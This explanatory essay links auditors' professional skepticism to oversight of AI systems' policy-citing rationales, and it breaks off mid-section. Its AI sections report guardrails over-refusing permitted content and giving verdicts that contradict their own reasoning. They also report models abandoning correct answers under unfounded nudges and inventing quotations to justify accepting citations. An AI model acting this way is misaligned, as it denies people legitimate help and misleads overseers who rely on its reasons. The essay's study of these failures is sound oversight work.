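# What auditors' professional skepticism teaches about reviewing AI rationales

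## What does professional skepticism ask of an auditor?

Auditing standards require professional skepticism, which means having a questioning attitude and assessing evidence critically. Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether readers can rely on them. Much of this work involves listening to explanations from the people who prepared the accounts, and those explanations can be fluent, well documented and wrong. Regulators often express concern in their inspection reports about how auditors apply skepticism, as Glover and Prawitt noted in *Enhancing Auditor Professional Skepticism* (2013), a paper that the six largest audit networks commissioned. Accounting researchers have spent decades running experiments on when auditors accept explanations they should reject. People who oversee AI systems face a similar task when a system cites the applicable policy to justify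 its conclusion.

### What an audit is

A company's executives, called its management, prepare its accounts and explain them to the auditor, who works for an outside firm that the company pays. Every line in the accounts contains claims, which auditors call assertions. For example, "patents, $40 million" implies that the patents exist, that the company owns them and that $40 million is an acceptable figure under the accounting rules. The auditor judges which assertions are most likely to be wrong, gathers evidence on them, and keeps a written record, called the working papers, of the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. Finally, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects, where "material" means big or important enough to matter to a reader.

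Auditors aim for reasonable assurance, so their opinion is not a guarantee. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' national edition of the international standard on fraud, describes reasonable assurance as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance".

An invented example shows the difficulty. A company carries a patent on a battery coating at $40 million, and a rival launches a competing product, so management has to assess whether the patent can still earn back that amount. It forecasts cash flows of $8 million a year for eight years and discounts them at 10 percent, because money that arrives later is worth less. For a yearly cash flow C, a discount rate r and n years, the value is C × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r, which here comes to about $42.7 million, so the company has no loss to report. But if the coating sells for only six years,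 the value falls to about $34.8 million and the company has to report a loss of more than $5 million. Changing only the discount rate, to 12 percent, brings the value just under $40 million.

Much of the evidence an auditor would use to check whether eight years is right comes from people who work for management. The sales department supplies the sales forecast, the company's engineers estimate the coating's useful life, and staff who deal with customers report how they reacted to the rival. Outside the company, a patent register gives the date of legal expiry (though not the date on which a better coating will make the patent worthless), and market data help the auditor assess the discount rate. Under the revised fraud standard, auditors must also compare management's past estimates with what later happened, to see whether the errors lean in one direction, as they would if the last three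 forecasts were all too high. Still, an auditor who finds an inflated estimate may be unable to tell a lie from a mistake, according to the standard's guidance.

### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt. Its general standard, ISA 200, defines professional skepticism as an attitude that includes "a questioning mind," alertness to conditions that may indicate misstatement due to error or fraud, and "a critical assessment of audit evidence." *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), by the IAASB's staff, quotes this definition and adds that there is no single way to demonstrate the attitude.

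The definition leaves open what an auditor should assume at the start. On the neutral view, the auditor "neither assumes that management is dishonest nor assumes unquestioned honesty," in the words of an American standard that Glover and Prawitt quote. On the other view, presumptive doubt, the auditor leans towards suspecting error until the evidence shows otherwise. The standards mostly read as neutral, but they require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue, however honest its managers have seemed in the past.

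Does the starting point matter, if both auditors go on to look at the same evidence? It does whenever the evidence is less than conclusive. Suppose one auditor starts with a 5 percent chance that the patent forecast is inflated and another starts with 30 percent. Both then receive a supporting market study of a kind that is three times as likely to turn up when a forecast is sound as when it is inflated. The first auditor's estimate drops to a little under 2 percent, the second's to 12.5 percent. If each of them stops work at 5 percent, the first closes the file and the second keeps digging. (The figures are invented, and real auditors do not compute such things, but the structure is the same.)

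The accounting scholar Mark Nelson favored a view closer to presumptive doubt in his 2009 review, *A Model and Literature Review of Professional Skepticism in Auditing*, which shaped much of the later research. He defined skepticism by the judgments and decisions it produces, which reflect a heightened assessment of the risk that an assertion is incorrect, given the information the auditor has. On this definition, a more skeptical auditor needs more persuasive evidence before accepting that an assertion is right. One of his reasons was that regulators tend to cite a lack of skepticism when an audit has failed, so in effect they already hold auditors to a standard of presumptive doubt.

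Nelson's definition implies that an auditor can be too skeptical. More doubt means more testing, and an auditor who doubted every assertion equally would run a slow, expensive audit in which most of the extra work found nothing. Glover and Prawitt therefore treat skepticism as a continuum matched to risk. Most assertions fall in a broad neutral range. Significant risk or a susceptible account calls for presumptive doubt, and known fraud calls for complete doubt and the methods of a forensic investigator. The continuum excludes complete trust. This approach is sensible but incomplete, and the audit networks that paid for the paper would also bear the cost of a standard that required more doubt. The harder problem is that the level of doubt depends on the auditor's own risk assessment. An auditor whom management has already reassured will assess the risk as low and, in keeping with that assessment,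 ask few questions. Glover and Prawitt do call for the auditor to revisit the assessment throughout the audit, but that helps only if something turns up that prompts the auditor to reconsider.

Doubt may also be hard on auditors themselves. IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, published a summary of research from 2013 to 2015 that includes a survey of audit professionals by Cohen and colleagues. Those who leaned towards presumptive doubt felt that they fitted their jobs less well, trusted their organizations less and were more inclined to leave. Neutral skeptics felt that they fitted their jobs better and were less inclined to leave. A survey can't establish whether the doubt or the dissatisfaction came first, but if the pattern is real, firms may be losing some of their more suspicious staff.

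### From evidence to judgment to action

Nelson's review also contains a two-stage model of how skepticism comes about. In the first stage, the auditor uses evidence to judge how likely an assertion is to be wrong. The auditor's knowledge, traits and incentives affect how he or she interprets that evidence.

In the patent case the evidence is the forecast, the rival's launch and the record of earlier forecasts. Knowledge determines what the auditor notices. Someone who knows the battery industry may see at once that eight years is a long life for a coating, while someone who does not will see a tidy spreadsheet. Glover and Prawitt make a similar point when they warn that skepticism without expertise in accounting, auditing and the industry is not enough for good judgment. Traits are stable features of the person, such as a general disposition to doubt. Incentives pull both ways, since a lawsuit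 is a reason for care and a tight budget is a reason to move on. (How far rewards and penalties change auditors' behavior is a large subject in itself.)

In the second stage, the auditor acts or fails to act on the judgment. Acting might mean asking for customer contracts, bringing in a valuation specialist, or insisting on a write-down. Knowledge, traits and incentives also affect this step. The second stage feeds back into the first, because new testing produces new evidence and each outcome shapes the auditor's view of whether speaking up is worth it.

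Judgment and action are kept apart mainly because an auditor can form a judgment privately and with little effort, while acting on it takes time and often starts a quarrel. An auditor may believe that six years is the realistic figure and still sign off on eight because the deadline is on Friday and the finance director has already answered the question twice. Under the guidance in the revised fraud standard, auditors should stay alert near the end of an audit, when time is short. The guidance includes an example in which management's lack of cooperation and undue time pressure kept a team from resolving a contentious issue. An auditor may also run extra tests out of habit, or to satisfy an inspector, without doubting anything.

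The distinction between judgment and action affects how to interpret the research. Experiments that ask auditors to rate the likelihood of a misstatement measure judgment, while those that count the hours auditors would budget for further testing come closer to measuring action. A remedy that improves auditors' judgment may not change what they do, in which case it won't change the accounts either.

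### Can a questionnaire find the skeptics?

If traits affect skeptical judgment, an obvious remedy is to hire people with the right ones, and the profession has debated doing so. That requires a way to measure them. The standard instrument is a questionnaire that the accounting researcher Kathy Hurtt published in 2010. Respondents rate their agreement with 30 statements on a six-point scale, so totals range from 30 to 180. The statements cover six dimensions: a questioning mind, suspension of judgment, the search for knowledge, interpersonal understanding, self-confidence and self-determination. Researchers generally take the Hurtt scale to measure the neutral view. To measure presumptive doubt, they use an older 25-item scale of trust in other people and reverse the scores.

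The Hurtt scale is reliable, meaning that people's answers to its items correlate with one another, but high scorers may not behave more skeptically in an actual task. Khan and Oczkowski examined this in *The link between trait and state professional skepticism* (2021), where "state" skepticism is the kind an auditor shows in a particular judgment or action. They collected 72 correlations from 14 studies and ran a meta-regression, a method for pooling results and identifying features of the studies that explain why they differ. Of the correlations, 55 were positive and 17 negative. The average, weighted toward the more precise estimates, was 0.106, which means that the trait accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in the outcome. After they corrected for publication bias (the tendency of positive findings to be published more easily), no statistically significant link remained.

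This result is striking for anyone who hopes to improve audits through hiring, but it is weaker than it looks because the 14 studies measured very different things. Some had auditors judge an explanation from management or estimate the likelihood of fraud. Others related the trait to auditors' income, to how much support they thought their partners gave them, or to how far accounting students already identified with the profession. We shouldn't expect a questioning mind to predict all of these, so an average across them is weak evidence about the task that matters here.

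Some individual studies did find a link in tasks closer to real auditing. According to the IFAC summary, Hurtt and colleagues found that auditors who scored higher on the trait caught more inconsistencies when they reviewed working papers. In an experiment with Dutch auditors, Quadackers and colleagues found that presumptive doubt predicted skeptical judgments, including assessments of management's explanation, better than neutrality did. Khan and Oczkowski, however, found the reverse across studies, with lower correlations where researchers had used the reversed trust scale. Few studies used that scale, and one of them was a survey in which doubters reported less support from their partners, so differences in the outcomes measured may explain some of the conflict.

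Khan and Oczkowski also found that the link was stronger among graduate auditors than among seasoned professionals, and weaker when the case in the study carried low risk. Robinson and colleagues, also in the IFAC summary, reported that when risk rose, auditors with low trait scores increased their skeptical behavior more than those with high scores. The situation can therefore make up for some of what the person lacks. Partly for this reason, recent work has shifted its focus from fixed traits to the mindset that a particular task puts an auditor in.

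### Whether auditors may accept records as genuine

For years, the fraud standard, ISA 240, allowed auditors to assume that documents were genuine unless they had reason to believe the contrary, which is in some tension with professional skepticism. In the wording adopted by the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, auditors "may accept records and documents as genuine." The general standard, ISA 200, gives the same permission but immediately adds that auditors must consider whether information is reliable. *Professional Skepticism in the 2014 IAASB Handbook*, a compilation by the South African regulator, IRBA, reprints the passage.

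The IAASB deleted the sentence when it revised ISA 240 in 2025. It also removed a reference to the auditor's past experience of management's honesty, so that auditors would approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes." The revised standard applies to audits of periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so for companies that report by calendar year, it will first apply to the 2027 accounts.

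The deletion has a limited effect in practice. An auditor who comes to believe that a document is not authentic must investigate further, as before. The new guidance lists possible signs, such as duplicated serial numbers, unfamiliar fonts, and an electronic file last edited after the date on which it was supposedly final. But auditors do not have to run procedures designed to look for these signs.

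According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), accounting firms and professional bodies responding to the consultation generally worried that the deletion would seem to widen auditors' duties, while regulators generally wanted the permission removed from ISA 200 as well. The PIOB (2026), the public-interest body that oversees the IAASB, agreed with the regulators and cited major scandals in which auditors had failed to deal properly with falsified documents. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) opened a consultation on new evidence standards. The proposals, summarized in the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), would remove the permission from ISA 200 too. They would also require auditors to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, not just consider them as they must now. Auditors would still not need to consider the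 authenticity of every record. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027, and with the proposed lead time of at least 18 months, they would take effect in 2029.

These requirements do not make doubt the auditor's starting presumption. Some respondents wanted the fraud standard to require a "suspicious mindset" and to use verbs such as "challenge" and "question." The board declined because it did not want to blur the line between an audit and a forensic investigation. The overview page IAASB's *Professional Skepticism* records, however, that the board had already used those verbs in its guidance on accounting estimates. Auditors of estimates must also design tests that do not favor evidence agreeing with management, and must stand back at the end to weigh the evidence that contradicts it.

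For the battery patent, that guidance matters more than the argument over authenticity. The sales forecast is genuine, since management wrote it and nobody has tampered with it, but the auditor still needs to know whether it is too optimistic.

### The counterpart in AI oversight

In AI oversight, the overseer is the person or system that decides whether an AI system's output, such as a decision to refuse a customer's refund, may stand. A policy is the rule meant to govern such decisions. The rationale is the system's written reasons for the output, which may or may not reflect how it reached that output. An output is policy-citing when its rationale names a rule and argues that the case falls under it. Suppose a retailer's policy grants refunds for goods damaged in transit, and the system cites that clause in refusing a claim, saying the customer's photographs show ordinary wear. An overseer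 who reads only the rationale is in much the same position as an auditor who has only management's forecast. The clause is the right one and the argument is easy to follow, but the description of the photographs comes from the system whose decision is under review.

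## How can a justification cite the right rule and still be wrong?

A justification can cite the right rule and still be wrong about the facts, what the rule's words mean, or whether an exception applies. Suppose a home insurer uses an AI system to decide claims. A customer pulls out her dishwasher on March 3, finds the floor beneath it has rotted, and claims $14,000 for repairs. Her plumber's report describes a pinhole leak in a supply pipe, with mineral deposits that take months to build up. The system approves the claim with this rationale: "Clause 4.2 covers sudden and accidental water damage. The policyholder discovered the damage suddenly on March 3, and there is no sign that she caused it deliberately. The policy therefore covers the claim."

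An AI's rationale for approving a water damage claim can accurately quote the right policy clause and still misapply it. In this case, the clause requires the damage to be sudden, but the rationale shows only that the discovery was sudden. The insurer therefore pays for a leak that had been running for months. The customer is happy and won't appeal, so the mistake will probably stay hidden unless an overseer checks the evidence against the clause's requirements as well as checking the citation.

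### The parts of a justification

The insurer must pay for damage that was sudden and accidental, unless an exclusion applies. To reach a decision, someone has to find the right rule, select the relevant facts, decide whether those facts fit the rule's terms and check for exceptions. In difficult cases, they also have to ask what the rule is for.

The rule can be wrong even when the clause number is right. The insurer may have reworded clause 4.2 in January while the system still quotes last year's text, or the clause may come from a policy that this customer doesn't hold. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, list eight ways a legal AI system's answer can go wrong, including citing a nonexistent source, relying on a law that a court has since overturned, and presenting a judge's dissent as binding. They argue that evaluators should check whether a source exists, supports the exact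 claim, applies to the situation, is current, and has the authority the answer gives it.

The selection of facts is harder to check. The claims system's rationale correctly states the date of discovery and the lack of intent, but it leaves out the plumber's report. An overseer who checks each factual statement in the rationale against the file will confirm them all. To find the omission, the overseer has to read the file independently or ask what else is in it.

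The next step applies the rule's terms to the facts. The rule uses "sudden" to describe the damage, but this step uses it to describe the discovery, which is easy to miss because the word is the same. Some cases are borderline, such as a hose that splits and drips for two days, where people can disagree in good faith about whether the damage was sudden. The pinhole leak isn't borderline, because "sudden" has to describe the damage however generously one reads it.

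Suppose the policy also excludes "leakage that continues for 14 days or more." The rationale doesn't mention this exclusion, which would settle the claim on its own. Taranukhin and Shwartz give a legal example of the same failure. Someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A system could answer yes and cite a real federal rule that sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases. But the next provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the cited rule doesn't support the answer, and a person who trusted that answer might give up on day 31 with a month still to go. In a pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz labeled 18 answers to six legal questions and found that citations could be real and relevant even when the advice failed. They wrote all 18 answers themselves, so the pilot shows that reviewers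 can tell whether a relevant citation supports the advice, but not how often deployed systems fail in this way.

Finally, a decision can fit the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. Insurers exclude long leaks largely because owners can prevent them through ordinary upkeep. Suppose a pipe bursts while a customer is abroad, and water runs through the house for 16 days. The 14-day exclusion literally applies, but a burst pipe is the kind of accident people buy insurance for. Appeals to purpose need care, because someone who dislikes a rule can nearly always think of a purpose it fails to serve. Still, a reviewer who never considers purpose will approve some refusals that nobody who wrote the policy would have wanted.

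Some evidence suggests that language models match a rule's words at the expense of its purpose. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) told three open models to reason through a long list of safety rules before answering. All three became less helpful on harmless requests. The researchers suspect that the rules made the models fixate on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. The rules didn't reliably make the models safer either. When harmful requests were disguised by an automated method, the rules raised the harmfulness score of one small model, LLaMA-3-8B, from 38 to 64 but lowered that of another, Deepthought-8B, from 69 to 41. A few simple principles with worked cases did better than the long list for all three models. These models are small or old by current standards, so the size of the effect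 may not carry over to newer ones.

### Auditors and the phrase "reasonably estimated"

Vague terms cause more trouble when the reader has a reason to prefer one answer. Motivated reasoning means interpreting rules or evidence to support a conclusion one has reason to want. An experiment tested auditors for motivated reasoning using a single phrase.

Accounting rules often depend on whether a company can "reasonably estimate" an amount, and the answer can raise or lower profits. Under American rules of the 1990s, a company that expected to lose a lawsuit had to record the loss once it could reasonably estimate the amount, which lowered its profits. Recording revenue at the time of sale raised profits, but a company that let customers return goods could do this only if it could reasonably estimate the returns.

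Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, used this property of the phrase. They asked experienced auditors to decide whether a client could use an aggressive accounting method, meaning one at or past the edge of what the rules reasonably allow, chosen because it gives the result management wants. The auditors had an incentive to allow the method and had to justify their decision by interpreting the relevant standard. One group's standard permitted the aggressive method if the amount could be reasonably estimated, while another group's standard required the conservative method under the same condition. The researchers also varied engagement risk, the risk an audit firm takes on with a particular client, such as being sued if the client fails.

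At moderate risk the auditors allowed the aggressive method, and at high risk they required the conservative one. In both conditions they interpreted the standard to match, so their reading of the phrase depended on which answer they needed:

| Engagement risk | An estimate would justify the aggressive method | An estimate would justify the conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Leaned towards "can be reasonably estimated" | Leaned towards "cannot" |
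| High | Leaned towards "cannot" | Leaned towards "can be reasonably estimated" |

The auditors seem to have chosen a safe outcome and read the phrase to fit it. Demanding better evidence at high risk could explain why one group leaned towards "cannot" when an estimate would have justified the aggressive method, but not why the other group became more willing to call the amount estimable when risk was high.

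This matters to reviewers because a cautious conclusion doesn't prove a careful reading. The auditors who required conservative accounting may have protected investors, but they distorted the phrase's meaning as much as those who allowed the aggressive method. The experiment doesn't show whether either group knew they were doing so. Some may have chosen an outcome and then looked for words to defend it, while others may have sincerely found the convenient reading more convincing.

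### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, based one of its accounting treatments on a close reading of a rule. Like other banks, Lehman raised cash through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards. A repo is in substance a short-term loan with the securities as collateral, and banks normally record it as one, keeping the securities on the balance sheet and adding the debt.

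The American standard on transfers of assets, SFAS 140, allowed a company to record a transfer of securities as a sale if it had given up control of them. Part of the test for control was whether the company held enough cash to buy replacements if the other party failed to return the securities. In transactions called Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash. It reasoned that $100 was not enough to replace $105 of securities, so it had given up control and could record a sale. It used the cash to pay down other debts just before the end of a quarter, published its figures, and bought the securities back a few days later. At the end of the second quarter of 2008, this took about $50 billion off Lehman's balance sheet and lowered its reported net leverage ratio, a measure of assets relative to equity, from 13.9 to 12.1.

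Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, published his report on Lehman in March 2010. He concluded that he didn't need to decide whether the transactions complied with SFAS 140, because the case against Lehman rested on disclosure. The bank's public filings described its repos as loans and did not reveal that it was booking tens of billions of dollars of them as sales. Even if every entry met the standard, readers of the accounts could be misled about how much Lehman owed.

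On disclosure, Valukas found "colorable claims" against several senior executives, meaning there was enough credible evidence for a court to rule against them. He also found a colorable claim of malpractice against the auditor, Ernst & Young, partly because it had not challenged the disclosures. A colorable claim isn't a finding of liability, and Ernst & Young maintained that the accounts followed the accounting rules.

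The case shows why it can be too narrow to ask only whether a treatment complies with the cited rule. Whether or not Lehman's argument about control was sound, an auditor who spent all the available time on it could have missed that the accounts as a whole concealed the bank's debt from the people they were supposed to inform.

### Errors in AI rationales

AI systems that apply written policies also misread them, and some researchers have begun to classify these errors. Much of this work concerns guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's incoming and outgoing messages. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail that gives a verdict of safe or unsafe, names the policy category that applies and adds a short explanation. Two computer science students then examined 160 of its outputs on a content moderation test, half with correct verdicts and half with wrong ones.

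Among the 80 wrong outputs, 20 misread a restriction in the policy or stretched it too far. Another 17 were over-refusals, in which the guardrail flagged content that the policy allowed, often because it failed to tell harmless intent from risky intent. In 10 cases the rationale supported one verdict and the guardrail gave the other, and in 4 the guardrail based its verdict on invented details. The paper leaves the remaining 29 errors unclassified. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, the counts don't show how often the guardrail makes errors. The counts are also small, and the boundary between misreading a policy and over-refusing is unclear. Even so, misreading the policy was five times as common as inventing details, and a reviewer who looked only for fabrications would miss most of the classified errors.

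The students also judged the explanations for the 80 correct verdicts. One found 75 of them valid and grounded in policy, and the other found 76. They agreed on 77, but two people who both approve nearly everything will usually agree by chance. Li and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.88, which would be excellent, but their table gives about 0.65.

A correct verdict can rest on a poor rationale. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make a timid dog aggressive, and the guardrail has to judge the chatbot's reply. It correctly labels the reply unsafe, but its explanation discusses only the user's question. The guardrail can also reach the right verdict while naming the wrong rule. On a test containing only harmful requests, it flagged 97 percent of them but picked the right policy category for only 58 percent.

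The 10 contradictory outputs failed at a different step from the water-damage claim. The claims system misread the clause and reached a conclusion that followed from the misreading. A contradictory guardrail may instead apply the policy correctly in its rationale, then give a verdict that contradicts it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) scores the two steps separately, each from 1 to 10. "Policy grounding" measures whether the rationale applies the policy correctly, and "decision entailment" measures whether the verdict follows from the rationale.

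They divide failures of the second link into under-enforcement, where the rationale identifies a harmful request but the guardrail lets it through, and over-enforcement, where the rationale supports allowing the request but the guardrail blocks it. A reviewer can often spot either failure without knowing the policy, by checking whether the verdict matches the reasons given. A grounding failure such as the water-damage rationale is much harder to see. Its approval would follow if discovering damage suddenly did make the damage sudden, so the rationale would score well on entailment.

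Wang and colleagues combine the two scores into a weighted average, S = λG + (1 − λ)E, where G is the grounding score, E is the entailment score and λ sets the balance between them. An average is convenient for training, but it can hide a serious failure. With equal weights, a rationale that scores 3 for grounding and 10 for entailment gets 6.5, the same as one that scores 6.5 on both. It would be safer to require a minimum on each score when deciding whether to accept an output.

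Both scores seem worth having, though the measured gains are small. The team used them to filter the guardrail's training examples, then removed one score at a time. With both, the larger version of the guardrail achieved an average F1 score of 81.6 for detecting harmful requests (F1 combines how many harmful items a system catches with how often its alarms are right). The average fell to 79.9 without the grounding score and to 80.9 without the entailment score. A language model assigned both scores, so they may share the blind spots of the rationales they are meant to assess. The results also don't show how many confident misreadings got past the scoring model.

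### Real citations that don't support the claim

In 2023, a New York court penalized two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Anyone with access to a legal database can catch that kind of error. A misgrounded citation, which points to a real source that does not support the claim, takes more work to catch because someone has to read the source. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters on a public tracker of AI errors in court involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. The true share may be higher, because the tracker includes only errors that someone noticed, and misgrounded citations are harder to notice than invented ones.

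In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether another AI system could do the reading. He took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted some of them. The easiest version replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and a harder version replaced it with another case from the same document. The hardest kept the case and changed only the page number, so that the cited page dealt with the same dispute but usually didn't support the claim. Each model received the passage and the text of the cited source, and had to decide whether the source supported the passage and explain why. The table gives the range across 14 model configurations.

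| What the models did | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Caught an unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Caught another case from the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Caught the wrong page of the right case | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| Wrongly flagged a valid citation | 4–44% | 5–52% |

The models did well when the source was on the wrong topic and much worse when it was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. To find out why, Verma examined citations that GPT-5 had wrongly accepted. In one, the passage quoted a court's view that "statements must be analyzed in context," but the corrupted citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 explained that the page "explicitly says" something to that effect and gave a supporting quotation that did not appear there. About two-thirds of the missed errors had rationales of this kind. These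 rationales were themselves misgrounded, and their confident wording could easily reassure a lawyer who didn't open the source.

Some of the missed errors may not have been errors. Three legal analysts who labeled a sample agreed with the test's answers 84 to 88 percent of the time, and a neighboring page can support the same claim. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But the gap between how often the models caught wrong cases and wrong pages is too large to blame on a few mislabeled items, and more capable models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than either of the smaller Claude models in the test.

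Suppose 100 out of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page, and a firm checks them all with GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting. On court opinions, that model caught 60 percent of wrong pages and wrongly flagged 13 percent of valid citations. At those rates, it would catch about 60 of the bad citations and raise about 118 false alarms. About 5 percent of the citations it accepted would be bad, down from 10 percent of the original set. To get that improvement, a lawyer would have to look up 178 flagged citations, and would still file the other 40 bad ones.

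Verma also gave the models stricter instructions, telling them to check that any quoted words appeared on the page and not to accept a source just because its topic fitted. On court opinions, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages, depending on the model, but false alarms also rose by 1 to 25 points. The instructions made the models more likely to reject any citation, including valid ones. For some models the change was still worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 points more of the wrong pages, while its false alarms rose by only one point.

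Models may also choose a source when none of those available is right. Demir gave models questions in which they read an extract from a court opinion and pick which of five statements describes the ruling in a case the opinion cites. In 1,670 questions, he replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case and let the models answer that none applied. Six generative language models still picked a statement in 38 to 86 percent of them. Demir ran these models at low reasoning settings, and most were small, cheap versions, so the rates probably overstate the problem for the best current models.

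He also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them picked a wrong statement in 30 percent of the questions, but it declined to answer 26 percent of the questions where the right statement was available, compared with under 8 percent for every generative model. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. In legal work, an unnecessary "none of these" means someone has to do a search, while a wrong citation may reach a judge.

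Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that citations alone don't justify relying on an output. They say users should also be able to see which evidence supports a claim and how strongly, find out why the system chose that source, and challenge the result. Their framework is philosophical and untested, but it suggests a practical improvement for the insurer. A link to clause 4.2 helps the overseer very little, but showing the clause, the 14-day exclusion and the plumber's report side by side would make the error much easier to find.

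### How outside pressure enters a rationale

Hackenbrack and Nelson varied the pressure on auditors and found that their interpretations changed with it. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) ran a comparable experiment on nine language models. They asked the models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then repeated the questions with a nudge, such as a remark that experts or most people favored one answer. The nudges contained no evidence and could favor either the benchmark's answer or the other one.

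When the models answered directly, strong misleading nudges made them abandon a correct answer to a moral question 37 percent of the time on average. Asking them to reason first raised this to 51 percent. The researchers classified 500 reasoning traces from cases in which a model had followed a misleading nudge. In 82 percent of the moral traces, the nudge had shaped the reasoning so that the argument led to the wrong answer. In 16 percent, the reasoning reached the correct answer, but the model gave the other one. For factual questions, the figures were 63 and 35 percent.

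These percentages cover only cases in which a model gave in to a nudge, so they don't mean that models include nudges in their reasoning 82 percent of the time. Without any nudge, the models agreed with the benchmark on only 50 percent of the moral questions, which is no better than chance. A "correct" moral answer may therefore have been luck, and a model with no firm basis for its answer has little reason to keep it under pressure. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also old by now.

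The distinction between the two kinds of trace still helps a reviewer. A careful reader can see that something is wrong when the reasoning supports one answer and the system gives another, but there is no such mismatch to notice when the nudge has shaped the reasoning itself. For example, if the customer with the rotten floor adds a note saying that her brother-in-law, a lawyer, is sure the policy covers her, the claims system might argue fluently that discovery is what counts and never mention the brother-in-law.

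### Is an unfaithful rationale worth reviewing?

A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the system actually reached its output. Researchers disagree about how much reviewers lose when a rationale is unfaithful. Skeptics argue that reviewers learn little about what produced a verdict from a rationale composed to fit it, and that approving such a rationale creates false confidence in the system. Others see a rationale as an argument, which people can judge without knowing where it came from.

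The way developers train some guardrails gives the skeptics reason for concern. To create training examples for GSPR, Li and colleagues gave another model the correct verdict and category and asked it to explain them. Wang and colleagues did much the same for ConsisGuard. Both teams filtered the results, but the explanations still came after the verdicts. In its next stage of training, GSPR earned rewards for the right format, verdict and category, but not for a sound explanation. A guardrail trained this way may well learn to write good explanations, but the training doesn't ensure that its verdicts depend on them.

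Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, defend reviewing rationales despite doubts about their faithfulness. They point out that people hold one another to account for the explanations they offer, since nobody can observe the thinking behind them. They argue that even a rationale a system writes after the fact reveals something about its priorities. To test this, they trained three models on either ordinary social norms or inverted ones, then gave them dilemmas about secrets and favoritism. Models trained on the inverted norms justified their choices with self-interested reasons, such as avoiding bad consequences for themselves or the user, and the researchers could trace some of that language to the training data.

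This is decent evidence that rationales can carry information about training, but weaker evidence that they explain individual decisions. A change in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, could suppress or bring out the same patterns. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the models trained on inverted norms used safety language, such as "setting boundaries," to justify keeping things hidden, so a reviewer looking for reassuring words would have found them.

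Much of the dispute goes away once one asks what the reviewer is trying to decide. To decide whether the water-damage approval may stand, the overseer needs the clause, the exclusion and the plumber's report. The approval is wrong however the system arrived at it, and the rationale helps by showing where the argument breaks. Auditors are in a similar position with the battery patent. They can test whether eight years is a realistic life for the coating without knowing how management came up with the number. (How well people do this when they have a persuasive AI rationale in front of them is a separate, empirical question.)

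Faithfulness matters much more when the overseer has to decide whether to let the system handle the next 10,000 claims. To decide that, changing the facts of a claim and checking the verdict works much better than reading more rationales. The insurer could submit the same claim twice, once with a plumber's report describing a pipe that burst that morning and once with a report describing a year of dripping. If the system approves both and cites clause 4.2 each time, the report had no influence on the decision.

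## Why do auditors accept management's explanations?

An auditor who doubts the battery patent's $40 million value can estimate the cash flows independently and compare the result with management's. Auditing standards allow this, but auditors seldom do it. For *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about complex estimates such as fair values and write-downs. The auditors overwhelmingly preferred to check the details of management's estimate. Auditors are also influenced by how confidently a manager speaks, the kind of explanation the manager gives, and their own wish to agree.

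### Checking an estimate piece by piece

In the patent case, an auditor working this way would trace the cash flows to the sales forecast, the coating's life to a memo from the engineers and the discount rate to a valuation specialist's range, then redo the arithmetic. Every part would agree with a document. If next year's budget showed half of the coating's production line closing, that would contradict the forecast of steady sales for eight years, but an auditor who only traces the parts would have no reason to open the budget.

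In interviews, the auditors described failures to notice that an estimate conflicted with other data inside the company or with conditions outside it. They also described relying too heavily on specialists to find and challenge the critical assumptions.

Griffith and colleagues identify two root causes. The standards and the firms' own policies emphasize verifying management's model, and the firms divide knowledge between auditors and specialists. In the patent case, the specialist may approve the discount rate without seeing the budget, while the auditor who has seen it may not know how much it should change the valuation. Checking piece by piece works well for accounts with little uncertainty, and the researchers argue that firms extended it to estimates because it was already accepted. Regulators' inspections reinforce the habit, and firms are reluctant to give it up without a clearly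 better replacement.

On this account, an auditor can sincerely try to be skeptical and still miss an unreasonable estimate. But interviews only record how people describe their work, so they can't establish how often the habit led auditors to accept a wrong figure.

### Taking a bigger sample of biased evidence

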